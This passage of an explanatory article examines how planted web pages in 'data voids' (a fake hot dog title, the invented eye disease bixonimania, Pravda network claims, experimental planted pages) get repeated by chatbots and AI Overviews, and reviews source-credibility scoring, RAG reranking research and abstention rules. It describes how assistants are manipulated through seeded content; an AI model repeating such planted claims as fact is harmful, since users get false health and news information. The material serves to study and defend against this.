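Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. Nobody had been asking which technology journalist eats the most hot dogs, so no page existed that could contradict Germain. His own website was a reasonable place to look, because people's sites are often the best source on their hobbies. A careful person might have written that Germain claims to be the champion, but Gemini and ChatGPT left out the attribution that would have made the answer accurate.

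The test involved one claim, so it is no better a measure of rates than Ray's article was. It also does not show that Claude is safer than the other assistants. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, many of the pages appeared in some responses but not in others, so a single question about any of them could have made an assistant look either gullible or careful.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, chose a subject with higher stakes. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls some of the clues they left that the condition was fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying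 Loser", his university and its city do not exist, the methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, the chatbots were discussing the invented disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", that Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and that ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text from the web gets into a model's training data. But answers that appeared within weeks of the first posts were probably based on live search, because companies usually need months to train and release a model.

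Some of the questions named the disease, but others only described symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and mentioned that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen. The chatbot then went through several more conditions before suggesting bixonimania. A person can therefore reach a data void without having heard the planted term, though in this case only after rejecting the well-documented explanations. Guerra and colleagues did not test this route.

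A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The journal has since retracted the paper. She has not said how many questions she asked or how many answers were wrong, so her project, like Germain's, shows that the error can happen but not how often.

### Why the rates differ

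A large part of the gap between 5% and 33% may come from the choice of questions. In the test of Pravda claims, the chatbots cited Pravda sites in none of their 96 responses about famous claims, but in 34 of their 320 responses to niche prompts (11%). Copilot cited them in 28 of its 80 responses to niche prompts (35%). Testing only Copilot, with only those prompts, would have produced a citation rate more than four times the published 8%.

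The 31% in the experiment with planted pages similarly depends on where Guerra and colleagues put the pages. Pages on the established site appeared in 56% of responses, so the overall figure might have been close to 56% if they had put all 56 pages there. It would have been zero if they had put them all on undiscovered sites.

The questions also differed in form. A chatbot can answer no to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", but "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?" contains a false premise that it has to reject to avoid the error. Training helps more with a question about Zelensky than with one about aircraft at a particular airshow, and companies have stronger reasons to make their assistants careful about war propaganda than about the colour of planes.

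The failure rate among the 416 responses to prompts about Pravda claims differs considerably depending on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Responses | Share of 416 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot supports the false claim and cites a Pravda site for it | 4 | 1% |
| The chatbot supports the false claim, with or without a Pravda citation | 21 | 5% |
| The chatbot supports the claim, or cites a Pravda site and describes "conflicting reports" | 31 | 7% |
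| The chatbot cites a Pravda site for any reason | 34 | 8% |
| The chatbot supports the claim or cites a Pravda site | 51 | 12% |

The broadest definition includes 20 responses in which the chatbot called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation. These should be counted separately from responses that misled the reader, since fact-checkers also often link to the stories they debunk. The argument for counting them as failures is that a reader who skips the explanation may take a Pravda address in the source list as an endorsement. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* raises this concern, noting that a link without an explicit warning can lend a site undue legitimacy. The ten answers about "conflicting reports" are harder to classify, because the chatbot never endorsed the claim but left the reader thinking that it might be true.

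In the experiment with planted pages, the corresponding figures are 31% for any appearance of the page and 22% for content without a flag. The 22% figure is the closer match to the 5% for supported claims. It is still more than four times as high, which is expected because every question leads to a newly invented claim.

All these figures also depend on the model version, and newer versions are not necessarily safer. In a small side test, Grok-3 supported false claims about the war in 10% of its responses, while the older Grok-2 supported none. The same model can also answer differently from one run to the next. On average, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed in 17% of cases about whether a Pravda claim was true, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

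None of these tests measured how often people ask questions that lead into a data void. Someone who wanted the overall rate of such errors would have to multiply two numbers:

share of all answers affected = share of questions that lead to a planted page × share of those answered without a flag

If one question in 500 led to a planted page and 22% of the answers passed on its content without flagging it, about one answer in 2,300 would be affected. The "one in 500" is invented, and the true figure could be far smaller. It would also vary widely between groups of people. Hardly anyone asks about Ulvexa until a seller recommends it in a parents' forum, and then the members may all ask in the same week. For them, the 22% is more relevant than the overall average. AI companies could estimate from their own records how often questions lead to planted pages, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends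 that they publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

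## Ranking sources by credibility

Many of the false answers described so far came from pages that a careful reader would have distrusted. Developers can identify such pages using a credibility score, a number for how reliable raters judge a website or page to be. They can use the score to reorder search results, exclude pages that fall below a minimum, or tell the model how much weight to give each page. These methods work best for well-known sites that someone has already rated, and pages in data voids rarely come from such sites.

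### Scores for whole websites

Raters usually score a whole website because nobody could read every page on it. Media Bias/Fact Check rates over 9,200 news sources for factual reporting. Failed fact checks count for 40% of the rating, sourcing for 25%, transparency for 25% and one-sidedness for 10% (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026, *The Rise of AI Search*). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a Washington University audit, instead uses PC1, which merges several sets of ratings by experts and the public into one score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

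A system can multiply such a score by a page's relevance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested the rule

score = similarity × λ

where similarity measures how well a document matches the question and λ is a fixed weight for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, the rule raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 2.4 documents to 3.6 on average.

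Suppose λ is 1 for a health agency and 0.4 for a blog. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36 and ranks below an agency page with a similarity of 0.5. But if every result is a blog, the rule multiplies every score by 0.4 and the order stays the same. The test also assumed that metadata, the descriptive labels attached to a document, would identify the weak sources, but someone who sells an invented supplement is unlikely to label their documents honestly.

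Giving weight to failed fact checks also creates a problem with new sites, because fact-checkers examine claims that have already spread. A new site about Ulvexa would have no failed checks. It might lose points for sourcing and transparency, but only after a rater had noticed it.

A score for a whole site also doesn't distinguish between its pages. PC1 has a separate entry for one section of Facebook, facebook.com/news, which scores 0.833, about twice as high as the rest of the site. But raters can't score every page separately. ResFrac's copy of The Onion's article was on a serious company's website, and the reports that brought the glue answer back came from established news outlets.

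### A minimum score

A cut-off removes every page below a chosen score, even if no pages remain, so it could have excluded the joke about eating rocks. The difficulty is deciding what to do with pages that have no score.

A system that excludes unrated sites loses a lot of ordinary material. This rule would have removed the 39.6% of AI Overview references collected by Xu and colleagues that had no PC1 score. The unrated sites included nfl.com, the official website of American football's main league. Media Bias/Fact Check ratings covered only 18.7% of the references that Aral and colleagues collected, so applying the rule with those ratings would have removed more than four fifths of them.

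If the system admits unrated sites, it also admits the pages that cause problems in a data void, such as those that Guerra and colleagues planted on new websites, because a new website has no record that could lower its rating below a cut-off.

A compromise is to start every site at a neutral score and adjust it as evidence comes in. For example, a rating system could use

score = (5 + checks passed) ÷ (10 + checks made)

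so that a new site begins at 0.5. A site that passes 40 out of 40 checks rises to 0.90, while one that passes two out of two reaches only 0.58. This is fairer to an honest newcomer than exclusion, but a dishonest newcomer also begins at 0.5, and in a void hardly anyone may check either of them.

Some systems try to collect this evidence automatically. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) gives every source a usefulness score and a reliability score. For each question, it samples sources in proportion to their usefulness, ranks the documents it finds, and writes an answer from the best ones. It then scores those documents sentence by sentence and updates the scores of their sources. Sources used for thousands of questions build up a detailed record, but the only page on an obscure subject may be used once a year, so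 its scores will be based on too little evidence to be very informative.

### Weighing pages instead of dropping them

In 2024 researchers proposed keeping the doubtful pages and telling the model how far to trust each one. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, called this credibility-aware generation. Their system labels each document high, medium or low, according to its relevance, its age and the reliability of its source. With R for relevance and S for source reliability, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and T for the document's age, the rule is

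adjusted relevance = max(R − floor(T ÷ threshold), 1)

credibility = min(adjusted relevance, S)

The "floor" function rounds down, so if the threshold is 30 days, a highly relevant article that is 70 days old drops two levels, from 3 to 1. Its credibility is then low even if it comes from an excellent newspaper, because the second line takes the lower of the two values.

In a data void, this rule can give every page the same label. A joke about eating rocks gets a 1 because its source is unreliable, even though it is highly relevant. A museum's guide to identifying rocks also gets a 1, because it has a reliable source but low relevance. The labels give the model no way to distinguish the false page from the one that is merely off the subject.

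Pan and colleagues found that the models of the time made limited use of such labels when they only appeared in the prompt. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 write explanations of how to get from labelled documents to a known correct answer, and trained three small models on them. One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with three fake articles for every real one. Another used 321 questions about recent events, where most documents were outdated or irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

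| Model | Test | Documents without labels | Documents with labels | Low-credibility documents dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fake news | 23.1% | 40.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Fake news | 20.4% | 31.5% | 22.3% |
| Mistral 7B with the new training | Fake news | – | 61.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Recent events | 57.9% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Recent events | 59.8% | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B with the new training | Recent events | – | 83.5% | – |

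Each fake-news question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Without labels, both untrained models did worse than guessing because the fake articles led them to wrong answers. The trained model did best in both tests. For the untrained models, dropping weak documents worked better than labelling them when the news was old or irrelevant, but labelling worked better when it was fake.

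Dropping pages helped surprisingly little against fakes, though it should have left only the real article. Pan and colleagues warn that credibility assessments are imprecise, so dropping pages can remove helpful ones too. Their own rule might drop a real article that matched the question poorly.

The training was not always necessary. When only half the articles were fake, GPT-3.5 with labels answered 60.4% of the questions correctly, outperforming two of the three specially trained models. Models have improved a great deal since then, and those that Schuster and colleagues tested in 2026 responded to the name of a source without such training.

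Label accuracy matters more for voids. In the fake-news test, the researchers knew which articles were fake because they had commissioned them from language models, so they could label all of them as coming from unreliable sources. In a separate test on three sets of general questions, they replaced their retrieval system's labels with perfect ones, which raised one trained model's score by an average of 14.4 percentage points. When they gave four untrained models labels on a scale from 0 to 9 instead of three levels, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons.

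Later systems try to make the judgement more precise. One method reduces the model's attention to low-scoring documents, so they influence the answer less. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, argue that a single score for a document cannot separate a false sentence from the true ones around it. Their system splits documents into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ulvexa, is safe for, children). A language model rates the credibility of every statement in advance. When a question arrives, the system combines this rating with the statement's relevance, keeps the best statements, and builds a chain of reasoning from them one step at a time. Jiang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents, with false material added to the documents, and report that it beat earlier methods.

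Rating individual statements could have helped with the glue claim, because a language model can identify "glue – thickens – pizza sauce" as bad cooking advice even when the sentence comes from a respectable newspaper. With Ulvexa, however, the name is new to the rating model, which has no more information to go on than the model that writes the answer.

Astute RAG, a 2025 method described in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), first prompts the model for information from its training, then combines this with the retrieved pages, tracking the source of each piece of information. It should have the same strength and weakness.

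### A requirement of independent sources

Instead of rating sites, an assistant could state a claim as fact only if at least two sites had established it independently. The rule needs no list of approved publishers, and it would have blocked the claim in Ray's article about the pizza-fuelled core update, which appeared on one site. But the assistant would need to know where each page got its facts, and a rewritten copy hides that. Someone who knows the rule can also get around it by publishing the same claim on two sites.

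The rule would also reject true claims. A village history society may have published the only account of when its hall was built. An assistant that applied the rule strictly would treat the society's page the same way as the Ulvexa seller's page.

A more flexible approach is to compare all the retrieved pages with one another. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) spreads trust through a network of documents, using a small model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. The experiments used artificial contradictions in three public question sets. In a real void, there may be no contradiction to detect because the seller's pages all agree and no one else has written about the product.

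Agreement among pages is also a poor guide when most of them are wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested models on questions they could already answer without searching. As misleading documents came to dominate the search results, the models gave more wrong answers, and those answers appeared more credible.

### Detecting satire and user-generated content

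Some lists, including Media Bias/Fact Check, identify satire by website. In part of their analysis, Aral and colleagues grouped Media Bias/Fact Check's satire category with questionable sources and conspiracy sites. They left this group out of their comparison of political leanings, partly because it put The Onion together with real misinformation. The group made up less than 0.5% of their data. An assistant should not use satire or misinformation as evidence, so the difference hardly matters for ranking.

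Labelling The Onion's website leaves copies of its articles, such as ResFrac's, unlabelled. Labels on the original can even make things worse. A filter that relied on them would have removed Cwmbran Life's roundabout story, which the site had marked as a prank, and kept the larger news site's unlabelled copy.

User-generated content is easier to identify because most of it is on a few large platforms. Xu and colleagues counted anything from 11 web addresses as user-generated, including Facebook, Reddit, YouTube, Quora and TikTok. They left out Wikipedia, whose volunteers follow editorial policies. This kind of rule needs only the page's address, but it treats a hospital's YouTube channel like an anonymous one. It also misses personal websites, such as the one where Germain declared himself hot dog champion.

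Assistants have good reason to be careful with forum posts. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* reports results from RAGuard, a test that uses real misinformation from Reddit. When the search returned misleading posts, every system did worse than it had with no search. Without the posts, a model can fall back on its training, which helps with questions about pizza or vaccines but is little use when someone asks about a broken part in an old tractor and a forum may have the only answer.

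### What Google's AI Overviews cite

Xu and colleagues measured which sources Google's system selects. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered them into Google from a server in the United States. AI Overviews appeared for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches, including 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other searches. They appeared for 84.3% of questions that began with "how", compared with 39.8% of those that began with "did". They appeared for only 7.5% of searches about politics, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects, but for 26.6% of searches about health.

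The sites that AI Overviews cited scored higher for credibility than the links on the first page of results (an average PC1 score of 0.732 versus 0.611). The size of the gap depends on which links are compared. A first page had about 32 links on average, and few people look at all of them, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison within each search, using only the links near the top.

| First-page links included | Average score of AI Overview references | Average score of first-page links |
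|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

On average, the first search result led to a slightly more credible site than those the AI Overview cited. Further down the results page, much of the difference in credibility comes from social media. User-generated content made up 49.9% of first-page links but only 14.2% of AI Overview references. For health searches, the figures were 26.7% and 10.7%.

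Xu and colleagues also compared PC1 with three other rating systems, each time using only the sites that both systems covered. PC1's gap in favour of AI Overviews was 0.133 on the sites shared with Media Bias/Fact Check, but only 0.008 and 0.005 on the sites shared with the other two systems. This may be because those two systems leave out most social platforms. If so, much of the advantage of AI Overviews comes from citing less social media, and their other rated sources are about as credible as those on the first page.

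On average, 29.8% of the domains that an AI Overview cited did not appear on the first page of search results. These sources had a slightly higher average score than the references that did appear there (0.757 versus 0.724), and only 3.4% of them were user-generated content. Google's system evidently looks beyond the first page, which could help when a good source exists but ranks poorly in ordinary search.

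Aral and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about quality. They ran 11,372 searches from existing collections, such as questions typed into Google and Quora, in up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites and significantly more low-credibility sites than ordinary search did. But the researchers had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites, and they grouped medium and low credibility together as "low", so a site with occasional errors counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories.

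The rating list alone does not explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues still found an advantage for AI Overviews using factuality ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The two studies also differ in their searches, their dates and how they grouped sites. The later study has better coverage and a finer scale, so its result is probably the better guide to AI Overviews in 2026, provided that "more credible" means more credible than the whole first page.

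Neither study provides much evidence about data voids, because trending searches are popular and journalists usually cover what many people want to know. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent rare searches. Also, 39.6% of the cited references had no score, and the share would probably be higher for obscure subjects. A system can have an excellent average score across topics like the Oscars, basketball and a Moon mission and still rely on a seller's website for Ulvexa.

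### Good sources and unsupported claims

A credible source helps only if the answer reports it correctly. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the pages cited. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. In 7.0% of all cases no cited page mentioned the claim, in 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and in 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another. Two people checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with the model on 98.

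The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not read posts and videos on social platforms. If these supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, since many pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

The paper's summary describes source quality and claim fidelity as largely independent, which would mean that better sources alone cannot fix unsupported claims. But the paper gives no figure for the correlation between the two, and its results by category suggest some connection. The five categories with the highest fidelity (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) all had above-average source scores, while shopping, technology and education had below-average source scores and more unsupported claims. This evidence is also weak, because the categories differ in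 many other ways.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes an accuracy test that the AI company Oumi ran for the Times. Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

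Oumi's own account makes the second result less certain. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the comparison used only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable AI Overviews and citations from both periods. The percentages cover all answers, not only correct ones; among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. An answer failed if any of its claims lacked support, even a detail the question hadn't asked for.

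Oumi found that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims, far below the 89% in the Washington University audit by Xu and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, and Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while the audit used the full text of each page. A claim supported elsewhere on the page would fail Oumi's test. Oumi also sells tools for building AI models and used its own software to detect the unsupported claims, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

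Google said the study had "serious holes", arguing that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people really search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a corrected version that Google built. This answers the first objection fairly well, though the scores are for the models and not AI Overviews themselves. The second objection stands if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. For obscure questions, SimpleQA is arguably more informative than a list of trending searches, but it cannot represent true data voids because every question in it has a documented answer.

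In one of the errors, the AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It cited a Facebook post by his daughter that gave no opening date, an imprecise travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. A system that ranked newspaper reports from the time more highly might have found the right year, if the Gleaner's report was available online.

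### When no good page exists

The Gleaner's report was a better source for the system to find. Critics of credibility ranking can point out that a data void has no such page, so ranking can only put the least bad source first. They are right about Ulvexa, because no choice of weights will produce a paediatrician's assessment of a product that does not exist.

But a question that leads to a bad answer is not always a true void, as the glue answer showed. Sometimes a good page exists but uses different words from the question or ranks far down the results, and a system that searches more widely can find it. The extra sources in AI Overviews suggest that Google's system already searches more widely for popular searches.

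Credibility scores can also show that a void exists. If the most credible page that addresses the question scores 0.2, the assistant has a reason not to treat the page's claims as fact. A minimum score uses this information, which is lost if the system only ranks the pages. The check works only if the system considers relevance and credibility together, because otherwise a highly credible page on another subject could make the results look safe.

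### New, local and minority-language sites

A site can lack a good score because no rater has looked at it. PC1 covers 11,520 domains, which are more likely to include international news sources than a parish newsletter or a Gaelic community site. A ranking that treats "unrated" as "unreliable" would push such sites down even on the subjects they cover best. It could also create new voids, because small publishers with no readers have less reason to write the pages that would fill them.

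Language models may add to the disadvantage. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred popular sources when two sources disagreed, although most models also slightly preferred regional ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI search already neglects small sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited websites more often than ordinary search did, and to less popular sites less often. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the 100 most cited sites accounted for 57.1% of AI Overview references but 72.3% of first-page links, which suggests the reverse. Social platforms filled half of those first pages, and a handful of sites supplied nearly all of the social links, which could explain part of the contrast.

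Developers can reduce the harm by recording "unknown" separately from "unreliable" and by letting a source's score vary by subject. A local paper could then rank highly for a council meeting and lower for a cancer treatment. Aral and colleagues propose quotas to make AI search draw on a wider range of reliable sources. Quotas would help small publishers that already have a good rating, but someone still has to identify which unrated sites are reliable, and a seller's new website may look as professional as a charity's.

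### Who rates the sources

Any credibility score involves judgements that people may dispute. Media Bias/Fact Check rates political leaning separately from factual reporting, but one-sidedness still counts for 10% of the factual rating. A partisan magazine that never prints a false statement can therefore lose points for its choice of stories. Some readers will think this is right because selective facts can mislead, while others will think it penalizes the magazine for having opinions.

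Different raters often agree, which supports the use of ratings. Lin and colleagues, who created PC1 in 2023, reported that different sets of ratings for news sites corresponded closely. But agreement is weaker evidence when one measure includes another. Xu and colleagues tried three alternatives to PC1. Like PC1, two of them gave AI Overviews higher scores than first-page results, but both come from ratings that went into PC1. The third, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed a tiny, statistically insignificant difference in favour of first-page results.

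An assistant without an official credibility score still ranks sources. Search engines order pages by rules that outsiders cannot inspect, and language models favor some publishers over others. Someone chose these rules and preferences, or let them arise from training without examining them. A published score at least gives a site's owner something specific to challenge.

Companies can also change their policies without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews appeared for 1% of COVID-19 searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. They describe the change as happening almost overnight and link it to an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2025 against what he called federal censorship. However, they collected their data in two periods about ten months apart, so they cannot tell how quickly the change happened. The category contained only 74 searches, but the increase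 was far larger than for other subjects, so Google probably changed how it treated COVID-19 searches. In 2025, AI Overviews about COVID-19 displayed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects.

Aral and colleagues want governments to require audited reports on which kinds of sites AI search cites and how often its claims lack support. For subjects such as public health, they also suggest a minimum number of visible links to different sources and a fast appeal when a system repeatedly omits authoritative sources. That appeal would help a health ministry whose pages never appeared. The owner of a small site with an unfairly low rating would need a different appeal, with the right to see the reasons for the score and ask someone other than the original rater to review them.

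## When an assistant should decline to answer

When the only page on a question has a low credibility score, an assistant can use the page anyway or abstain, which means declining to answer or withholding the AI-written answer because the evidence is too weak. An assistant that never abstains will repeat whatever fills a data void, but abstaining whenever there is any doubt will withhold many correct answers, especially on obscure subjects, where the evidence is usually thin.

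### Three points at which a system can stop

A search engine can choose to show only the ordinary results, without an AI answer. This takes little computation because the system may need little more than the query, but many queries that it should decline to answer look harmless. For example, "Is Ulvexa safe for children?" has the same form as a question about paracetamol, and a system can't tell from the wording that the product is a hoax.

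Withholding more answers doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on recent false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. Google showed an AI Overview for all but three questions, and most of its overviews debunked the claim. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half, and most of those failed to debunk it. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed queries NPR sent to Microsoft, but that kind of fix depends on someone noticing and reporting each failure.

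A system can also search first and decline to answer if the pages it finds are not good enough. This is the natural point to catch a data void, because whether one exists depends on the pages the search finds.

Finally, the model can decline while it is writing the answer. By then it has both the question and the retrieved pages, so it may detect that a page contradicts what it learned in training or that the question contains a false premise. But it may still answer if its training favored answering over declining.

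### When an uncertain answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k, where k is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Rearranging p − k(1 − p) > 0 gives p(1 + k) > k, so the assistant should

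answer only if p > k ÷ (1 + k)

In terms of odds, the odds that the answer is right must be better than k to 1.

In the earlier calculation, a claim whose only source was one unknown page began with a 10% chance of being true. The page was three times as likely to appear if the claim was true, which raised the chance to 25%. The table applies the rule to this claim, and the last column shows how many independent pages of the same quality the assistant would need before answering.

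| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if p is above | Expected score with one page (p = 25%) | Independent pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | 4 |

One page is enough to justify answering only if wrong answers do very little harm (k below one third). For Ulvexa, 25% is also a high estimate, because a seller would publish a page whether or not the product was safe.

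The rule applies to the best answer the assistant can give, which may differ from the one on the page it found. If a claim has a 25% chance of being true, a flat "no" has a 75% chance of being right. Those odds justify answering when k is 1 and break even when k is 3. A question about the right dose of an unknown supplement can't be answered with "no", so the assistant doesn't have that option.

The assistant also needs a value for k. A wrong answer about a child's medicine does more harm than one about a hot dog contest, and the same answer may matter more to one user than to another. A developer could set a higher k for health questions, but the assistant would have to recognise those questions.

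### Why the model's own confidence is a poor guide

Estimating p is the harder problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of RAG systems, used two established methods. The first was to ask the model for its most likely answers and the probability that each was right. The second was to have the model answer a question 20 times and then ask it repeatedly whether the answers were correct.

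Both methods measure how sure the model is after reading the pages. If the only page about Ulvexa comes from its seller and calls it safe, all 20 answers may call it safe too, and the model may approve them because it has nothing else to check them against. The answers can therefore agree even if Ulvexa is unsafe.

Copied pages can lead an assistant to answer when it should decline. Suppose a model mistakes four copies of a page for independent sources, and so is 90% sure of a claim when it should be 25% sure. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses k = 3 points, the model's confidence implies an expected score of 0.6 for answering, but the correct figure is −2.

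A model can also be well calibrated on average (right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident) and still be badly overconfident on questions that fall in data voids. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. Of these, 950 concern well-covered subjects, and 94% of them are right. The other 50 come from data voids, and only 10% of them are right. In total, 898 answers are right, so the model's calibration looks almost perfect, although 45 of the 50 answers from data voids are wrong. Developers would have to test such questions separately to notice the problem.

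For these questions, the estimate has to include information that the page's author doesn't control, such as the site's record or whether anyone else has independently reported the claim.

### Whether the pages are sufficient

Joren and colleagues define a question as having sufficient context if the retrieved text supports some plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

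A system can judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient without knowing the right answer, so it can do this while a user waits. The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and retrieved text by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of their labels. They then tested how models answered the same questions. The table shows the results for the 45% of cases in which the text was insufficient. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the questions that the model declined to answer.

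| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 19% |

All five models declined at least half the time, but most were usually wrong when they answered. With k at 1, only GPT-4o scored better than it would have by declining all of these questions, and with k at 3, none did. The sample is small, about 52 questions, and the models are more than two years old.

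Declining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict for ordinary questions. On three larger sets of questions, leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes they used information from training or filled in a missing step, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. Training can't help in the same way with an invented supplement, so these figures probably overstate how often a model would answer correctly in a data void.

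Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. They used a simple statistical model to predict from these two signals whether an answer would be wrong, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Moving the cut-off changes the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers. At a given coverage, adding the sufficiency label increased the share of answers that were correct by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than five points on one question set when it answered about 70% of the questions. On another set, where Gemma rarely answered correctly, the label added nothing.

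Training a model to decline was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 examples, 400 of which had "I don't know" as the answer. Before this training, the model declined to answer 11.8% of one set of questions and got 59.4% wrong. When the 400 were examples with insufficient text, the trained model declined only 2.2% and got 74.8% wrong. A model trained only on the original answers never declined, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but far too little.

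### Sufficient but wrong

A joke page can count as sufficient. The definition deliberately allows text that supports a wrong answer, because a live system has no correct answer to check against. ResFrac's copy of The Onion's article fully answers the question "How many rocks should I eat?", so it would probably count. The system used for selective answering also divided long text into pieces and treated all of it as sufficient if any one piece was, so a single joke page among several serious ones could be enough.

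An assistant should decline to answer unless at least one page is both credible and sufficient to answer the question. If a system checks the results only as a group, they can pass both tests even when no single page does, as the rocks question shows.

| Pages found | Do they answer the question? | Is there a credible source? |
|---|---|---|
| Joke about eating rocks | Yes | No |
| Museum guide to identifying rocks | No | Yes |
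| Both pages, checked as a group | Yes | Yes |

The group passes both tests, although neither page justifies an answer. A safer method is to remove the low-credibility pages and then check whether the rest are sufficient. For the rocks question, this leaves only the museum guide, so the system abstains. For the cheese question, it leaves plenty of cooking sites, so the system can answer.

Removing those pages first also helps when sources disagree. Contradictory text counts as insufficient, so one conspiracy site could otherwise make the system withhold a hospital's answer. But the method still depends on credibility scores, so it has the same problems with unrated sites and with jokes quoted on credible ones.

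These tests mostly don't cover fringe questions. Joren and colleagues left out the category of questions with false premises from one of the sets they used.

### What models do with unanswerable questions

Even if the system passes weak pages to the model, the model can decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) measured how often 20 models declined to answer when they had no access to search. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, and others have a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, or leave out something essential. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram leaves out the dog's weight.

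The study counted an answer as abstention if it admitted uncertainty or pointed out a problem with the question, even without an outright refusal. A small language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

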